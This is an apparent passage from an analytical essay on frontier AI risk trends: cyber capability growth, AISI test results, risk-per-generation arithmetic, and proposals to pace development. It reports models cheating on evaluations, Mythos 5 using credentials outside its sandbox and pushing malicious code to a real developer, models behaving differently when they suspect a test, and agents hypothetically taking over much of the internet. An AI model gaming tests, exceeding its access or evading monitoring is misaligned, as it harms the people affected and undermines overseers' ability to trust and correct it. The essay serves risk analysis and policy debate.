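| METR, software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

Cyber ability has grown at nearly the same rate as general software ability, and both sped up after 2024. This is what one would expect if dangerous capability is mostly a by-product of general capability.

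AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The tasks are a bigger weakness, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and estimated the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what a model can do with a larger budget.

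Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored far above both of AISI's trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 23 months at 4.7 months per doubling. Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at such work, and six tasks is a small sample, but the gap is large. AISI could not tell whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy.

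AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The newest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had planned to use the range for several months (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

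A success rate that goes from 0 to 100% between two models has no meaningful growth factor. An attack, like a mathematical proof, succeeds only if every necessary step does, so a gradual gain in ability can produce such a jump. Once success is certain, cost is easier to track. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 61% between models released two months apart.

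The models achieved these results under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

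### Biology

Nobody seems to have published a comparable series of doubling times for biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes rapid improvement in every area it covers, but its eight-month doubling time applies only to some of them. For biology and chemistry, the main result is a comparison with PhD-level experts, whom models far surpassed in some aspects of both subjects, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

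Comparing models with experts can show when models overtook them, but not how fast the danger is growing. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score stops rising even if its knowledge keeps improving. Much of the danger also depends on things a written test does not measure, such as whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work. If that work is the main obstacle, better answers add little risk until AI helps with it too, when the risk could rise abruptly.

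### How often models misbehave

Unwanted behaviour shows no steady trend. In July 2026 AISI counted how often five models tried to break the rules of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs, so chance could move it by about three percentage points either way, and the three OpenAI models may have the same underlying rate. All five rates are lower bounds, since the automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

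AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is. It adds that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because stronger models may find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect. In the formula, q would stay at about 10% while D grew. If exposure and safeguards also stayed the same, harm would grow as fast as D.

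Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he estimated that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, even if they were no more misaligned than the agents in that attack. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The estimate is a judgement, but it shows how risk could rise steeply even if models' behaviour does not worsen.

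Other measurements have changed sharply. Anthropic tests whether its models use files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5 was also the most aggressive model that either Anthropic or AISI had tested, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), but its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had the lowest rate in AISI's count of rule-breaking. The tests differ, but together they suggest that behaviour got much worse and then much better within one family of models in eight months.

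Size does not seem to make behaviour worse either. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists scores from Anthropic's automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. All four went through the later stages of training in the same batch, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different generations would.

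### When models recognise a test

Both of Anthropic's results could be partly an illusion, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes a situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, researchers will measure a rate of 5.5%. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test 90% of the time, they will measure 1.9%, although its behaviour in real use has not improved.

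Fable 5.2, which had the best misalignment score, also had the highest score for test awareness. An OpenAI study of six models found that they voiced suspicion of being tested in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, compared with 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions it examined (Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026)). The problem predates the 2026 models. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one misalignment test of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised the test and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison 2025).

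For test awareness to explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test, the share of runs in which models suspected nothing would have to shrink about 13-fold, for example from 50% to 4%, even if they never misbehaved when they suspected a test. That is a large change, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases in one UK evaluation. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 came from better training and how much from awareness.

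A model that suspects it is in a simulation can still cause real harm. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

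### Exposure and safeguards

Exposure depends on decisions by companies, so it changes in steps. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low but noted that the general release of Fable 5 had created new ways for harm to occur. A release can raise the risk suddenly even if the model stays the same. Companies can also limit exposure. OpenAI told TRT Haber that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that users need extra security vetting for wider access.

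Some exposure begins before release, because developers use their best models internally. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That is a lead of about six months at the rate of 13.6 points a year that Anthropic had fitted to its earlier models. Few people use such a model, but they may give it access to the company's code and research, so counting users could understate the exposure.

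Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long companies can control access. AISI found that the best open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. The gap had previously been six to ten months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model that far behind can complete tasks about a third to half as long as those the best closed models can complete. Defenders therefore have less than a year from when a cyber ability first appears in a closed model until it appears in a model whose safeguards users can remove.

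Safeguards have improved on some measures. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, reports that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two model generations, or roughly 40-fold. That is much faster than any capability in the cyber series grew, but it doesn't mean that safeguards stop 40 times as much harm. If finding a jailbreak used to take ten minutes and now takes about seven hours, the extra time will deter casual users but not someone prepared to spend a day. Testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried.

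*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people or other AI systems catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### The chance of a catastrophe per generation

Average damage suits frequent and limited harm. For a single disaster, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems, forecasters usually give a probability for each model generation. If that probability is always 1% and the generations are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in six generations is

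1 − 0.99^6 = 5.9%

Suppose instead that the probability starts at 1% and doubles with each generation. The risk is then 32% in the sixth generation and about 51% in total over all six. The doubling must stop before the eighth generation, when the probability would reach 128%.

The usual repair is to let a hazard rate grow instead. The hazard h is the number of catastrophes one would expect in a generation if the world could recover and carry on after each. The chance of at least one is then

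p = 1 − exp(−h)

A hazard of 0.01 gives a probability of almost exactly 1%, and a hazard of 1 gives 63%. If the hazard keeps doubling, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Generation | Constant 1%: total so far | Doubling probability: this generation | Total so far | Doubling hazard: this generation | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
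| 4 | 4% | 8% | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| 6 | 6% | 32% | 51% | 27% | 47% |
| 7 | 7% | 64% | 82% | 47% | 72% |
| 8 | 8% | 128% (impossible) | – | 72% | 92% |

All the inputs are guesses. No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so forecasters can't estimate the starting 1% from past frequency. Infobae reports that a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, but this is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. The growth factor has no better basis, and the number of generations depends on what counts as one. The next table shows the total chance over six generations for different guesses.

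| Growth in hazard per generation | Starting hazard 0.1% | Starting hazard 1% | Starting hazard 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| Constant | 0.6% | 6% | 16% |
| 1.5× | 2% | 19% | 46% |
| 2× | 6% | 47% | 85% |
| 3× | 31% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

A constant 1% risk of catastrophe per generation and a risk that starts at 1% and triples each generation give the same estimate for the current generation but very different estimates for the next five. The lack of catastrophes so far provides little evidence for choosing between them.

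Over the long run, the direction in which the hazard changes matters most. A constant hazard of 1% per generation gives an even chance of catastrophe after about 69 generations, and the probability approaches certainty as more follow. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total probability never exceeds 2%. Lasting safety therefore requires the hazard to fall fast enough for its sum over all generations to stay small.

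Applying the time horizon's growth factor to risk assumes that behaviour, exposure and safeguards stay fixed while capability grows, but the evidence is that behaviour and safeguards change a great deal. At that factor, a tenfold increase each year, a hazard of 1% in the first year would rise to 10% in the second and 100% in the third, for a total probability of 67% over the three years.

### Correlation and near misses

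The calculations so far assume that each generation's risk is independent, but successive models share training methods, developers and perhaps flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current methods have a deep flaw that gives every generation a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that the risk is zero. The average risk for the first generation is still 1%, but the total over six generations is 4.7%, compared with 5.9% if the risks were independent. Over fifty generations it is 10%, compared with about 40%.

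In this example, each safe generation also makes it less likely that the flaw exists. After six, the chance has dropped from 10% to 5.6%, and the risk from the seventh generation is about 0.6%. But if the flaw becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, the safety of weaker models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. AISI's Zero Energy range shows that an ability can be absent in one model and reliable in the next.

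Near misses can lower the hazard if developers learn from them. For example, if greater capability and wider use would double the hazard each generation, but lessons from incidents cut the doubled hazard by a third, the hazard grows by a factor of 1.33 per generation. Starting from a hazard of 1%, the cumulative risk over six generations is then 13%, compared with 47% without those lessons. If the lessons cut the doubled hazard by half, the hazard stays constant and the cumulative risk is 6%.

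There were several near misses to learn from in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and Mythos 5's behaviour at AISI. Amodei said that similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic had come partly from imperfect filtering of broken training environments. Developers can fix that filtering. In late November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Developers have plausibly learned something from these incidents, but nobody knows whether their responses removed a tenth of the hazard or most of it.

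Learning from incidents also depends on noticing them. If monitoring gets weaker, the number of known near misses could fall while the true number rises, and developers would miss warnings while their safety record appeared to improve.

### A cap on pretraining loss

If safeguards do not improve as steadily as capability, developers could hold capability back until safeguards catch up. Jakub Pachocki proposed this in the November 2026 essay in which OpenAI published its loss figures. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not exceed each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI met a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

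Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It keeps changing when benchmarks saturate, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Since important abilities have appeared unexpectedly as loss fell, a limit on loss could also guard against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. As loss enters the range from 0.70 to 0.68, Pachocki expects models to gain new abilities and become more aware of tests, and auditing methods to become weaker.

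OpenAI is close to that range. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, and at the slower average pace since GPT-4, in about eight. So the industry would have less than a year to agree on a limit at 0.70 before OpenAI reached it. But Pachocki named no first limit or date (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it.

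A common limit would also require companies to measure loss on the same scale. Anthropic's Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on the company's own test data, and its best internal model of November 2026 had 0.225. A limit of 0.70 applied directly to those numbers would have ruled out every Claude model ever made. Developers could solve this by testing all base models on one shared text, though their tokenizers would still differ and the text would have to stay out of everyone's training data. Pachocki lists comparison between companies as a challenge and thinks more openness would help.

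### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he objects to basing a limit on it. This is partly because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 show. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks a model's loss indicates the least it can do, not the most.

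Kaplan also invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. A developer near the limit could make its loss look worse through ordinary training choices without weakening the finished product, and it would lose little revenue because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, which auditors could more easily catch. This objection is strong against a cap that relies on companies' own figures, but weaker if outside evaluators can examine the base model and how the company trained it.

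The most important objection concerning risk is that a cap could make behaviour worse. If developers could not improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and heavy training magnifies the effect of a flawed reward in any of them. As support, Kaplan cites the misalignment scores, which were better for larger models.

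Those scores do not test the claim directly. All four models went through later training together, so the comparison shows the effect of changing size, not of replacing size with reinforcement learning. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2's high awareness of tests further complicates the comparison. A better experiment would train a large base model lightly and a small one heavily until they reached the same capability score, then compare how often each misbehaved in situations it took to be real.

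Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models. He answers that AI monitors can improve along with the models they watch. The open question for Pachocki's proposal is whether monitors would keep pace, and the UK findings on monitoring give some reason to doubt that they would.

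### Other ways to pace development

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also score capability after all training, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators. Developers would also wait a number of days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI, an idea Amodei had proposed.

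This covers more components of risk than a cap on loss does, but it is harder to turn into a rule, because someone has to decide which measurement counts when several disagree. For instance, if a new model has a higher capability score and a lower rate of misbehaviour, the overall risk may have risen or fallen.

Existing laws rely on a much cruder measure, training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose extra safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, 机器之心 reports. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run, and Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25. This tenfold cut would bring more models under the law, but it would offset only about two years of progress if algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

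Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research on more capable models. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of compute goes to serving customers. Companies would log what each job used their chips for, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

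Limiting research to a fixed share of compute would slow progress for a while but not lower the long-run growth rate of research compute. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% leaves a company with 30% of its former research compute. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, research compute returns to its old level in about ten months and then continues to grow fourfold a year. To hold research compute constant, the company would have to cut the share to a quarter every year, from 20% to 5% and then to about 1%. Regulators therefore have to choose between a one-off delay, which gives people time to improve safeguards, and a limit that tightens every year for as long as compute keeps growing.
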